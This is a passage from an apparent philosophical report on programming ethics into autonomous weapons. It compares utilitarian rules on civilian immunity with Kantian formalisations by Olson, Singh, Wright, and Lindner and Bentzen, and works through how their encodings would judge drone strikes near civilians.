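People have made this argument about real wars. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian army against France in 1870, held that the greatest kindness in war is to end it quickly. Defenders of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki say that an invasion of Japan would have killed more people. In *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, Gabriella Blum (2010) argues that an absolute ban on killing civilians leads people to focus on the visible victims and overlook those who would die if the war went on.

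Hayashi (2025), in *The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers*, replies that attackers tend to be wrong about *p*. An attacker controls how much violence it uses, but not how the enemy responds. Prussia captured the French emperor in September 1870, yet a new French government fought on, and harsh reprisals against irregular fighters made the war more savage. Paris held out through months of siege, then fell because of a failed attempt to break out, an uprising and a looming food shortage, rather than the Prussian bombardment. A policy of giving in to brutality may also encourage more attacks on weak states, and the calculation should include the resulting deaths.

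These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that killing civilians will end a war, and so to lower *p*. But an act utilitarian has to accept the bombing if *p* is still high enough.

Both sides in a war can also use the theory to justify their attacks. In his reply to Brandt at the 1980 symposium, the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that both sides usually believe they are defending something of enormous value. A government that thinks its victory would preserve liberty for millions can justify almost any attack that makes victory more likely, and its enemy can reason the same way about socialism or national liberation. This is a serious problem for any weapon that measures gain across a whole war, because its owners would decide how much winning is worth.

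### Choosing rules by their results

Rule utilitarians try to avoid this by applying the calculation to rules instead of individual attacks. Nathanson (2012) observes in *Why utilitarian criticisms of noncombatant immunity are mistaken* that utilitarianism looks like an unlikely basis for protecting civilians, because it sets a goal, whereas civilian immunity limits how people may pursue their goals. Rule utilitarians answer that a strict limit can be the best way to reach the goal.

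The best-known version of this answer is in Brandt's *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972), which tests rules of war by whether rational and impartial people would choose them. In the 1980 talk, he imagined a conference of nations that expect to fight a war one day but do not know whether they will be the stronger side. The nations consider only welfare when they choose the rules, but the rules are then "absolutely binding" on soldiers, who may not break one even when doing so would be useful at the time.

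Brandt made this division because a commander in combat cannot be expected to work out the long-term utility of each option, so "the officer must go by a book". His example was an army manual's rule against using a nuclear weapon if it would cause more than 5 per cent civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He did not endorse the figure, but he liked that an officer could apply the rule using tables of blast effects and a population map; a machine could apply it the same way.

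According to the blog post *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008), Brandt also held that the rules must leave a country free to use enough force to overpower its enemy, because no country would obey a rule that required it to lose. This helps explain why the law does not count harm to enemy combatants when judging proportionality. A rule that forbade the strike on the mortar because of the crew's deaths might produce better results if everyone followed it, but armies would probably ignore it. A rule utilitarian can therefore base a workable rule on the total of +1.8, while agreeing that −1.4 is the more complete measure of the strike.

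The same limit weakens the case for protecting civilians. A rule utilitarian can easily justify a ban on abusing prisoners or looting an occupied village, since such acts contribute little or nothing to victory. But bombing the market might contribute a great deal. To justify forbidding it, a rule utilitarian has to show that armies that allow such attacks will usually misjudge them, or will provoke the enemy into doing the same, and that these losses outweigh the rare successes. The history Hayashi describes makes this plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave in war that evidence could overturn.

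A more general objection in the blog post is that impartial people need not choose utilitarian rules. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and arrived at rules that protect whoever ends up worst off. An impartial person might also refuse to let armies kill a few people to help many. Brandt needs a separate argument that such a person would be mistaken.

R. M. Hare, another utilitarian philosopher, placed the two kinds of thinking at different levels. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, Hare (1972) holds that people should learn general principles that usually lead to the best results, firmly enough to shape their character. More specific principles can help with particular cases and with conflicts between the general ones. For a weapon, the general principles would be the rules in its software, and its designers would do the more specific reasoning when they wrote and revised those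 rules. Hare's approach does not settle how often anyone should use the more specific reasoning during a war.

### Civilian immunity as a convention

In 1975, George Mavrodes gave an account that depends on consequences in a different way. The student paper *In Response to Mavrodes' "Conventions and the Morality of War"* (Frazier, 2006) sets out the steps of his argument. Mavrodes rejected other philosophers' claim that civilians are immune because they are innocent. He argued that the claim is circular if "innocent" just means "noncombatant", and that if the word means free from blame, it fits some soldiers and does not fit some civilians. A reluctant conscript, for example, may bear less blame for a war than a civilian who campaigned for it.

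Mavrodes therefore compares noncombatant immunity to driving on the right. Driving on the left is wrong only in a country where everyone else keeps right. Similarly, nations could save thousands of lives by agreeing to settle their disputes through single combat between two champions, but a nation that sent one champion while its enemy sent an army would lose. Confining the killing to combatants is a less ambitious agreement of the same kind, with the advantage that nations have partly adopted it. Mavrodes concludes that immunity is part of a convention that is morally better than unlimited war.

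The duty then depends on what the other side does. If the enemy attacks civilians, and attacking its civilians would help a just cause, a nation that refrains may be choosing the greater evil. A weapon built on this theory would need to track whether the enemy was observing the convention, and stop protecting civilians if it was not. Such a weapon would be unlawful, because Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. It would also be dangerous, because a false report of an enemy atrocity could lead it to attack civilians. Frazier adds that, without a duty to create better conventions, a nation's violence may be limited only by what its opponent does.

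Brandt's version is more stable because he thought a utilitarian rule could be morally required even if other nations neither accepted nor followed it. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, rejects both foundations, arguing that some restrictions on war are neither merely conventional nor based only on their usefulness.

### When breaking a rule would save lives

Either a rule utilitarian or a Kantian could write an absolute ban on attacking civilians into a drone's software. They would disagree about keeping the ban only if strong new evidence showed that allowing some attacks on civilians saved lives overall. The rule utilitarian would then have to rewrite the ban, while the Kantian would keep it. In either case, the drone itself does no utilitarian reasoning.

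An act utilitarian can also favour firm rules. The philosopher William Shaw, who argues that utilitarianism strongly supports the existing rules of war, holds that armies should train soldiers always to respect civilian immunity. He thinks soldiers are much more likely to attack civilians wrongly than to miss one of the very rare cases where attacking them would be best. Hayashi replies that this justifies the training but not every act that results from it. In one of those rare cases, a trained soldier who spares the civilians still acts wrongly by act-utilitarian standards, even if nobody should blame her.

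Even an accurate machine would have difficulty recognising the rare cases in which killing civilians would save lives. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 such cases in 100,000 occasions, and that a machine classifies 99 per cent of occasions correctly. It would identify 99 of the 100 real cases but also wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900 occasions, so about ten of every eleven attacks it made under the exception would be mistakes. The exception would save lives overall only if the average real case saved more than ten times as many people as the average mistake killed. Real machines would also have to predict whether an enemy will surrender, and nobody has shown that they could do this with close to 99 per cent accuracy.

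Some writers would allow exceptions only in extreme cases. Barnes, a United States Army officer, describes a "sophisticated utilitarian" commander who is committed to discrimination and proportionality because this usually leads to the best results. She refuses to torture a prisoner to find a bomb that will kill four soldiers and ten children, because the case is not extreme enough. Barnes contrasts this with a nuclear bomb that would kill a million people in Denver. He admits there is "no easy answer" to how she will recognise an extreme case, and relies on moral education and training exercises. A programmer would have to set a threshold between fourteen deaths and a million, and specify how certain the machine must be.

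Blum proposes a legal defence for people who break the laws of war to reduce harm. They would have to be protecting people other than their compatriots, reasonably expect their action to reduce the harm directly, and have no less harmful alternative. Hayashi objects that states wrote the absolute rules to take this decision away from the people fighting. Blum's defence would let a court examine one person's decision after the event, but an exception in a weapon's software would authorise the killing in advance, in every copy of the weapon. An enemy who discovered the exception could also try to trigger it with false information.

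For these reasons, a rule utilitarian should want the drone to refuse to attack civilians even when it calculates that attacking would clearly do more good. The drone can report what it has found, and people can look for a lawful way to save the same lives. If there is none, people the attack would have saved will sometimes die. A rule utilitarian accepts those deaths because the rule prevents more deaths elsewhere, and so has to keep checking that the rule does prevent more.

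## How a Kantian machine tests a rule of action

Kant's universal-law formula tests a maxim for contradiction instead of weighing its results. Kant held that some maxims fail for purely formal reasons, because an agent cannot consistently act on them while willing that everyone do the same. Computers can search for contradictions, so the formula attracted people who wanted to program ethics.

### Why the formula seemed to suit computers

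The philosopher Thomas Powers made an early case for a Kantian machine in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005). He suggested that a machine could check the maxim of a possible action for consistency, then classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The machine would not need to forecast and add up everyone's welfare.

Later writers gave further reasons. Singh argues that a utilitarian calculation grows with the number of people an action affects, whereas a maxim keeps the same form however many people the action affects. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that a plan of action has the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do this", which is also how programmers write rules.

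In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011; first version 2006), Powers notes that "consistency" could mean several things and considers three readings of the test.

On the simplest reading, the machine tests each maxim separately, deducing from the facts whether it is consistent. "I will lock the door and leave it unlocked" would fail. But most immoral plans do not contradict themselves so obviously, and Powers worried that the test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that do. He suggested supplementing the test with other maxims and "buttressing" rules.

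A second reading adds commonsense reasoning, as Kant did. His argument against suicide out of self-love relies on the claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) explains that Powers thought such claims would be hard to program because they hold in general but have exceptions. Even Kant might have allowed someone to give up their life to save people they love. In ordinary logic, one exception refutes a general claim. A machine would need a non-monotonic logic, which would let it withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information without rejecting the rule behind it. For example, a program might conclude that a bakery is open because it is Monday, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Monday is a public holiday.

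On the third reading, coherence, a new maxim has to fit with the maxims the agent already holds, much as a new belief has to fit with old ones. For example, a nurse who always tells patients the truth might consider adopting a maxim of calming frightened patients. If the two maxims clashed, she would have to amend one of them. Logicians study this kind of adjustment as belief revision, but *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that it is unclear how a machine would update its system of maxims.

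Powers did not work out any of these readings in a detailed logic. In 2018, *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* still described formalizing the universal-law formula as an open problem, and formalized the humanity formula instead.

### The test step by step

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic that carries out the test. A maxim in this logic has the form "I will do this action for this purpose", and the test has four steps:

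1. State the agent's maxim, *M*.
2. Turn it into a universal law, UL(*M*), under which everyone with that purpose does that action.
3. Suppose that the agent wills the universal law and also wills to act on the maxim in the same world.
4. Look for a contradiction. If there is one, acting on the maxim is impermissible.

In symbols:

Perm(*M*) ⇔ Γ, Wills(*a*, UL(*M*)) ∧ Wills(*a*, *M*) ⊬ ⊥

Here *a* is the agent, Γ is a set of facts about the world, and ⊬ ⊥ means that no contradiction follows. Willing something is different from wanting it. A hermit might be delighted if everyone stopped helping each other, but that has no bearing on whether he can will it without contradiction.

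The logic also includes principles about rational agents. An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it and does not will its opposite. An agent who acts for a purpose must believe that the action is a cause of that purpose.

Olson's first example is a version of Kant's lying borrower. Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. The universal law cannot be that everyone lies to Jan, so the logic replaces the names with variables. The law becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". The machine also needs three facts:

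- Someone other than Karli wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof begins with Karli willing the universal law. Since someone else wants travel money, she wills a world in which that person makes a false promise. By the third fact, she also wills that nobody believes promises to repay. By the second, she wills that such promises get nobody money, including her own promise to Jan. But in willing her maxim, she wills that her promise to Jan does get her money. She has willed a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

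The third fact is the weak point. Taken literally, it means that one false promise anywhere destroys all trust, but banks go on lending despite some fraud. It also makes the universal law unnecessary, because Karli's own lie would be enough to stop Jan believing her, and the maxim would produce a contradiction even if nobody else adopted it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". If lenders stopped believing promises only when most borrowers lied, the contradiction would depend on other people adopting the maxim, as Kant intended.

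### Murder, and what counts as a contradiction

Philosophers disagree about which kind of contradiction should make a maxim fail the test. On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if the action would be inconceivable if everyone adopted the maxim. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would disappear, so nobody could make a false promise. This interpretation works for actions that depend on a convention. Singh describes a case where it does not work, in which a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing does not depend on a convention, so it would still be possible even if everyone did it.

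On the practical interpretation, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone adopted the maxim. Singh and Olson both use this interpretation.

Olson applies the test to murder. Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired ahead of her and hold the job securely. Under the universal law, everyone who wants to hold a job securely ahead of another candidate murders that candidate. The machine needs two facts: someone else wants to be hired ahead of Karli, and murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. Under the universal law, someone murders Karli, so killing Jan does not secure Karli the job. This contradicts her maxim, which requires that the killing secure the job, so the maxim is impermissible.

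In another example, Karli plans never to help anyone, so that she has more time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But everyone needs some help to stay alive, at least in infancy. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is not alive, although she must be alive to will anything.

In the promise and murder cases, the purpose in the maxim defeats itself, which Kantians call a contradiction in conception. This kind of contradiction leads to a perfect duty, which specifies exactly what to do or avoid. Refusing all help leads to a contradiction in the will, because it conflicts with something an agent needs in order to have any purpose. This leads to an imperfect duty, which leaves some choice. Karli must help someone at some time, but need not help everyone who asks.

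Olson's logic can distinguish perfect and imperfect duties, but it gives an odd result if Karli kills Jan out of hatred, only because she wants Jan dead. If everyone killed the people they wanted dead, killing Jan would still achieve her purpose, so there is no contradiction in conception. If somebody wants Karli dead, the universal law leads to her death, which is a contradiction in the will. By Olson's definitions, the duty not to kill out of hatred would then be imperfect, and Karli would have to refrain only "sometimes, and to some extent". Some Kantians think that murder involves a contradiction in the will, but a designer of armed machines needs a duty not to murder that applies in every case.

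The duty to help also has a technical flaw. The logic keeps the purpose fixed when it turns a prohibition into an obligation, so the resulting duty is that Karli must help someone in order to have leisure time. Kant would not have recognised that as the reason for helping.

### Singh's program

Singh had already written the universal-law formula into Isabelle, a program that helps users find and check proofs. The formula is built on dyadic deontic logic, which expresses obligations that depend on a context. O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. For example, apologising might be obligatory for someone who has arrived late. Singh added about 100 lines of code to this logic, including the universal-law formula as an axiom. In Singh's version, a maxim has three parts (the circumstances, the act and the goal) instead of Olson's two. The axiom prohibits a maxim if everyone adopting it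 would make it ineffective.

Singh found that the axiom leads to an inconsistency unless it excludes badly formed maxims, whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. An example is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". After Singh excluded such maxims, an automatic search confirmed that the logic was consistent.

Lies and jokes both involve saying something false, but a lie succeeds only if someone believes it. Singh supplied the assumption that nobody believes a statement if everyone who makes it is lying. From this, the program proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

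A harder case is the murderer at the door, who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Critics say that the formula forbids lying to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would not believe them. Korsgaard replies that this murderer is hiding his intentions and assumes nobody at the house knows them, so he does not expect a lie. Lying to him would therefore work even if everyone lied to murderers they recognised. Singh's program also found the lie permissible, but its proof did not use the assumptions about what the murderer believes, because they were too weak to produce a prohibition.

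Singh also ran eight tests of fidelity to Kantian philosophy, including whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the system could prohibit natural acts such as killing. The new system passed all eight, while the underlying logic without the Kantian axiom passed none. A 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy, in which an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passed two. The new system's perfect score is unsurprising because Singh used the tests to guide the work. It shows that the program matches one respected reading of Kant, but not that it would make good decisions outside the laboratory.

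### The case for a Kantian machine

The main attraction is that nobody has to list forbidden acts. Suppose a program is evaluating a plan to post fake reviews of a restaurant. If every restaurant did this, customers would ignore reviews and the fakes would not attract anyone. A machine with these facts can work out that the plan is wrong, even if its designers never thought about reviews.

The machine also evaluates the purpose of an action. Olson compares a murderer who cuts someone with a knife to a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life. A rule against causing harm would forbid both, unless someone added an exception for surgery. The surgeon's maxim passes the universal-law formula without an exception, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted on it.

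People can also inspect the reasoning. Isabelle can list the facts it used in a proof, so a person who disagrees with the verdict can see which fact to challenge. Singh contrasts this with Delphi, a system that learned from people's moral judgements. An early version returned the verdict that its user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could determine why. Kim and colleagues add that a machine trained on human behaviour also learns human prejudices, and that how people behave does not show how they ought to behave.

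Whether a machine can have a will is a separate dispute. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that a system could be aligned through the universal-law formula without being a moral agent.

These are advantages over a fixed list, but the machine still depends on people to supply the facts in its proofs and word its maxims.

### The facts behind the verdict

In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible unless it leads to a contradiction. A machine with no information about how lenders respond to lies would find no contradiction in the false promise and would permit it. A machine that can do serious harm should instead forbid any maxim it lacks the information to test.

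The machine may also be unable to prove that there is no contradiction. Olson's logic includes first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every set of first-order statements whether a contradiction follows. A search that has found no contradiction after an hour might still find one later. Olson therefore treats a maxim as impermissible unless the machine can prove it permissible. This default is sensible when the search is unfinished, but it doesn't help when the machine lacks a relevant fact, because the search can then finish without finding a contradiction.

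Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour in which an ethical principle determines what has to be true for an action to be right, and observation determines whether it is true. Their version of the universal-law formula is:

◇ₐP[∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)]

Here *C* stands for the agent's reasons, *A* for the action, P for "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ for "agent *a* can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act the same way while the reasons still applied to her and she acted on them. In the paper's example, a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it. Researchers could check this by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

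Under the same test, an ambulance may not use its siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did so, other drivers would start ignoring sirens. Evidence for such a prediction is hard to collect because the situation is hypothetical, and drivers who say what they would do in it may be wrong.

McDonald objects that this test covers only half of Kant's formula. The test rules out a maxim if a world where everyone follows it is impossible, but Kant also ruled out maxims that lead to a possible world nobody could rationally will. Kant accepted that people could exist in a world where nobody helped anyone. The test therefore permits a maxim of never helping others, which Kant condemned. Olson's later logic avoids this gap by treating survival as something every agent must will.

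Kim and colleagues add two principles. An action must produce at least as much utility as any other ethical option. It must also respect autonomy, meaning it must not conflict with another person's ethical plans without that person's informed consent. McDonald thinks the autonomy principle is too strict, because it would stop a party guest from taking the last slice of brie if another guest wanted it. He also argues that the three principles together are too lenient, and gives two cases.

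In a case McDonald calls Lock, people buy self-driving cars under a contract that keeps them locked inside unless they are going to do whatever most benefits the greatest number. In Veer, all drivers agree that a car facing an inevitable crash may swerve towards pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people in the car. In both cases, everyone has agreed to the arrangement, and it is possible and maximises utility. McDonald says both arrangements are still wrong because they treat people merely as means, and that a machine needs the humanity formula to recognise this.

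Lock is a convincing counterexample, because the contract makes its buyers a means to other people's welfare. Veer is less clear, because the car does not use the pedestrians to save its passengers. Swerving onto an empty pavement would save the passengers just as well. If one of the pedestrians is a child who never agreed to the policy, the autonomy principle already forbids the swerve.

### Describing the maxim

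Every version of the test starts with a maxim, and the same action can fit many maxims. Olson points out that Karli's murder of Jan is also the destruction of a collection of cells. The logic might well permit the maxim "I will destroy a collection of cells in order to get a job", because people could destroy cells in many harmless ways. Olson assumes that the machine receives a suitable description and accepts that choosing one probably requires moral judgement. The word "murder" already contains some of that judgement, because it means a wrongful killing.

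Adding circumstances to the maxim can also make the test give the wrong answer. In Singh's example, a man called John Doe decides to lie for money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie, and lenders would still trust everybody else. The maxim passes, although the lie is no better than Karli's. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to prevent this, but accepts that they matter to moral reasoning.

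A poor description can also make a harmless action look wrong. Singh mentions critics who worry that the formula forbids a man from marrying another man, because there would be no children if all men did so. Kantians reply that the man's maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone could adopt. A machine would need to know that people generally marry for love, rather than because of their partner's gender, to find that maxim.

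Kim and colleagues partly solve this by stating the agent's reasons as generally as the agent holds them. The thief would have taken a bracelet just as readily as a watch, so his maxim is about items on display. John Doe would presumably still lie if he changed his name, so his name is not one of his reasons. Engineers could similarly change one detail of a situation and see whether a machine's decision changes. This would remove irrelevant details but would not ensure that the machine had detected the relevant ones.

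In Singh's example, an AI-operated drone is deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory, and shrapnel is likely to harm civilians in the hospital next door. Singh suggests the maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, to end the war soon. The drone could just as truthfully describe its plan as bombing a weapons factory to reduce the enemy's supply of shells. That description leaves out the hospital, so the proof could not include the patients.

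Singh's program does not choose between these descriptions. It would need another component to turn a real situation into a maxim, and Singh describes how to do this as an open problem. The component could use rules of thumb about which circumstances are morally relevant, or machine learning. If it learned from people's descriptions, it could bring back the prejudices that a Kantian machine was supposed to avoid.

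### When duties conflict

A machine might also have two duties that it cannot both fulfil. Wright explains in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* why this is dangerous in standard deontic logic. Suppose one law requires a court to punish anyone who intentionally kills, and another forbids it to punish minors. If a minor intentionally kills someone, the court must both punish and not punish her. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any action was obligatory.

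Kant denied that duties could conflict. Wright thinks this is plainly false as a description of the law. For example, a state might require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency might then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand on public authorities. Enforcing contradictory laws is unjust, so someone with legitimate authority has to revise them or decide which takes priority.

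Wright's program uses answer set programming, a method that finds every consistent set of conclusions the rules allow. Each law includes a clause that lets it give way to another. For the young killer, the program finds three sets. In the first, the court punishes her and the rule about minors gives way. In the second, the court spares her and the rule about killers gives way. In the third, both rules give way and the court decides nothing. Wright removes the third set by requiring a ruling. Someone then has to choose between the other two.

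In another example, a person who has been attacked and has tried to retreat shoots and kills someone. The program again finds two answers, one in which the law against murder forbids the shooting and one in which the law on self-defence permits it. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, so Wright adds an exception for self-defence to the rule on murder. The program then gives only one answer, that the shooting is permissible.

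This approach avoids the problem of describing maxims. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) takes the same approach and focuses on what Kant called duties of right, which the state may enforce. These duties concern only outward conduct. A builder who finishes a house because she fears a lawsuit has kept the contract as fully as one who believes in keeping her word. A machine can therefore comply without having the right purpose, or any purpose.

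*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* applies this idea to two versions of the trolley problem. A bystander on a footbridge may not push a man into the trolley's path to save five people, because the enforceable duty not to kill takes priority over the ethical duty to rescue. The driver of a trolley that will hit either one person or five has conflicting enforceable duties not to kill, and the law has to resolve the conflict. The paper does not accept that the driver should turn simply because one violation is better than five, since it is unjust to violate one person's rights for a greater good.

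A machine built this way loses much of what made the universal-law formula attractive. It no longer works out for itself what is wrong, and it judges purposes only where the law mentions them. It also still depends on how actions are described. Wright's program receives "attacked" and "retreated" as facts, but a security robot would have to decide whether a man lifting a metal pole was attacking someone or putting up a tent.

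If two answers remain, Wright's program does not determine which to choose. A court can take months to decide, but a machine may have only seconds, so lawmakers would need to find as many conflicts as possible before anyone used the machine. They could do this by running the program on thousands of invented cases.

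## Kantian rules for choosing targets and limiting civilian harm

Kant wrote little about how soldiers should fight. The main limits he set on conduct in war appear in the essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), and most of them protect trust between enemies. The essay's sixth article forbids a state at war to do anything that would make mutual trust impossible once peace returns. Kant's examples include hiring assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason in the enemy state. He reasoned that without some trust, a war could become a war of extermination.

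The *Doctrine of Right* allows a state under attack to use any means of defence except ones that would make its subjects unfit to be citizens. Kant rules out using them as spies or assassins, and suggests that snipers who lie in wait for individuals count as assassins. *Kant's Spies*, an article on these passages, argues that his objection is as much political as ethical, because underhand methods destroy the trust that a lasting peace requires. A drone that waits for an officer to leave a crowded café before firing resembles Kant's sniper, although the law may require it to wait.

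Kant also proposed a test of publicity, under which a policy is unjust if it can succeed only in secret because everyone would oppose it if they knew. An army cannot announce each ambush in advance, but it could publish the rules in its drones' software. The test is less useful against threats, because a general who threatens to bomb a town unless it surrenders wants everyone in the town to know.

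None of these limits is a rule of discrimination or proportionality. Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, is disappointed that Kant never explicitly endorsed civilian immunity, but thinks readers can safely infer it. Kant held that an army robs a conquered people if it takes their belongings, because their state waged the war and they did not. He also never grants a right to kill innocent people, even in self-defence. The first ground is weak, since Kant adds that the state waged war "through" its people, which is at least as true of conscripts as of civilians. The second is stronger, because it protects only people who are not attacking anyone.

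Orend finds no rule in Kant requiring proportionality in the conduct of war. Kant wrote that a state's rights against an unjust enemy are limited in quality but not in quantity, so the state may use any method that is permissible in itself as much as its strength allows. On this view, a drone's designers would have to consider whether a missile strike is an honourable kind of attack, but not how many people it would kill in the market.

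### Aiming at the threat

Other writers build on Kant's moral theory instead of his remarks about war. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) bases limits on warfare partly on human dignity, which even wrongdoers and unlawful combatants keep. An attacker therefore has duties to enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

In his 1972 essay, Nagel defends a position he calls absolutism. He does not derive it from Kant's formulas, but he shares the idea that a person can fight an enemy and still treat him as an end in himself. His principle is that something about the person under attack must justify the attack. For example, a passenger may argue with a taxi driver about the fare but should not flatten one of his tyres, because the tyre has nothing to do with the dispute.

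In Nagel's military example, a man is throwing grenades at a machine-gun post. The gunner may shoot him because he is the threat, but she may not distract him by shooting his wife and children, who are standing nearby, which would use them as a means of getting at him. Nagel regards the bombing of Hiroshima as the same act on a larger scale, since the United States attacked a city's inhabitants to pressure their government.

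For Nagel, then, "innocent" means "currently harmless", which avoids Mavrodes's objection about blame. A hairdresser who supports an evil government is innocent in this sense, while a reluctant conscript driving a tank towards the enemy is not. In *The Killing of the Innocent* (1973), Jeffrie Murphy similarly counted people as combatants if it was reasonable to believe that they were engaged in an attempt to destroy you, whether or not they were to blame for it.

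Among people who support an army without fighting, Nagel also separates those who contribute to soldiers' weapons and logistics, and so to the threat, from those who serve soldiers' needs as human beings, such as food and medical care. A drone that followed this principle could attack the arms-factory workers and the port-bound ammunition driver, whom the law protects on the ICRC's reading. It would also spare an army cook in uniform, although he is a combatant under Additional Protocol I.

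"Currently harmless" is also ambiguous. A soldier asleep in a barracks is harming nobody, but the law allows an attack on him. Nagel could reply that the soldier is part of the threat because he belongs to an armed force that is pursuing its objectives. If so, a machine has to judge people by their role rather than by what they are doing at the time.

The same principle limits how an attacker may treat soldiers. Nagel objects to weapons that cause more suffering than it takes to stop a soldier, including napalm and flamethrowers, because they attack the man and not only the soldier. He suggests that an attacker should be able to justify an act to its victim. Someone about to bayonet an enemy could say, "It's either you or me," but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. Nagel admits that a utilitarian would offer this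 justification. He tentatively answers that treating someone horribly creates a special relation to that person, and that a benefit to the world at large may not be enough to justify the treatment.

### The humanity formula as a program

Nagel's principle depends on judgments about what an attack is aimed at. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), by Felix Lindner and Martin Bentzen, replaces such judgments with a calculation about causes. A programmer lists an action, its consequences, its goals and the people involved. The programmer also records which events affect which people, and whether for better or worse. The program then applies these definitions:

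- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them.
- Under Reading 1, an action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and is necessary for one of the goals.
- Under Reading 2, an action treats a person as a means if the action, or anything it causes, affects that person, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal.

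An action is permissible if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too:

Permissible(*a*) ⇔ for every person *p*: Means(*p*) → End(*p*)

An event is necessary for a goal if the goal would not have come about without it. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. Alice's delight is necessary for his goal, so he treats her as a means. He treats her as an end only if her happiness is also one of his goals. Otherwise, the program forbids the gift, even though everyone gains from it. Harm can also be permissible. A man may have his own leg amputated to survive, because the goal benefits him.

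The two readings lead to different results in the trolley problem, where the goal of pulling the lever is to save the five. Under Reading 1, the one person on the other track is not a means, because the five would still be alive if he survived, so the program permits pulling the lever. Under Reading 2, he is a means because pulling the lever causes his death, and he is not an end because no goal benefits him. The program therefore forbids pulling it. The program permits doing nothing under both readings.

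Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, while Reading 2 may be closer to what some people expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to the programmer.

### The formula applied to a missile strike

Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss weapons, so the following application of their definitions is this report's own. The target is the ammunition lorry beside the market, with an enemy soldier at the wheel.

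In the first case, the goal is to kill the driver. His death is both a consequence of firing and the goal itself, so he is a means under either reading. The definitions allow an event to count as necessary for itself, and the paper's examples rely on this. No goal benefits him and one harms him, so he is not an end. The program therefore forbids the strike, even on an otherwise empty road.

This rule is strange in war, where the law allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants. Lindner and Bentzen notice a similar problem with self-defence. Someone who fights off a murderer would have to make some benefit to the murderer one of her goals, such as keeping him out of jail. That might work if the attacker survives, but a soldier gains nothing from being killed.

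Now suppose that the goal is to disable the lorry, and the programmer lists the deaths as separate consequences of firing. The missile would disable the lorry even if the driver or any bystander survived, so none of their deaths is necessary for the goal. Reading 1 therefore counts nobody as a means and permits the strike, and it would do so even if the missile killed a thousand bystanders. Under Reading 2, everyone whom the strike kills is a means and nobody is an end, so one death is enough to forbid it. A slight injury would also be enough, because the program records only whether an event affects someone for better or worse, not by how much.

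The answer also depends on how the programmer records the harm. In the paper's model of a false promise, the act of borrowing harms the lender. If the programmer similarly records that firing the missile harms the bystanders, an act necessary for the goal affects them. Reading 1 then counts them as means and forbids the strike, even though the missile, the lorry and the number of deaths are unchanged. This example supports Olson's criticism that the formalisation relies on an informal and subjective notion of who is affected.

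The definition of a necessary event causes another problem when there are many victims. Suppose a drone bombs a market to make a garrison surrender. The garrison would surrender after 40 civilian deaths, and the bomb kills 50. If the programmer lists each death separately, no single one is necessary, because the garrison would have surrendered without it. Reading 1 therefore counts none of the 50 as a means and permits the bombing.

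| How the programmer describes the strike | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is the driver's death | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The goal is to disable the lorry, and the deaths are separate consequences | Permitted, however many die | Forbidden if anyone dies |
| The goal is to disable the lorry, and firing itself harms the bystanders | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The goal is a surrender, which 40 of the 50 deaths would have been enough to cause | Permitted | Forbidden |

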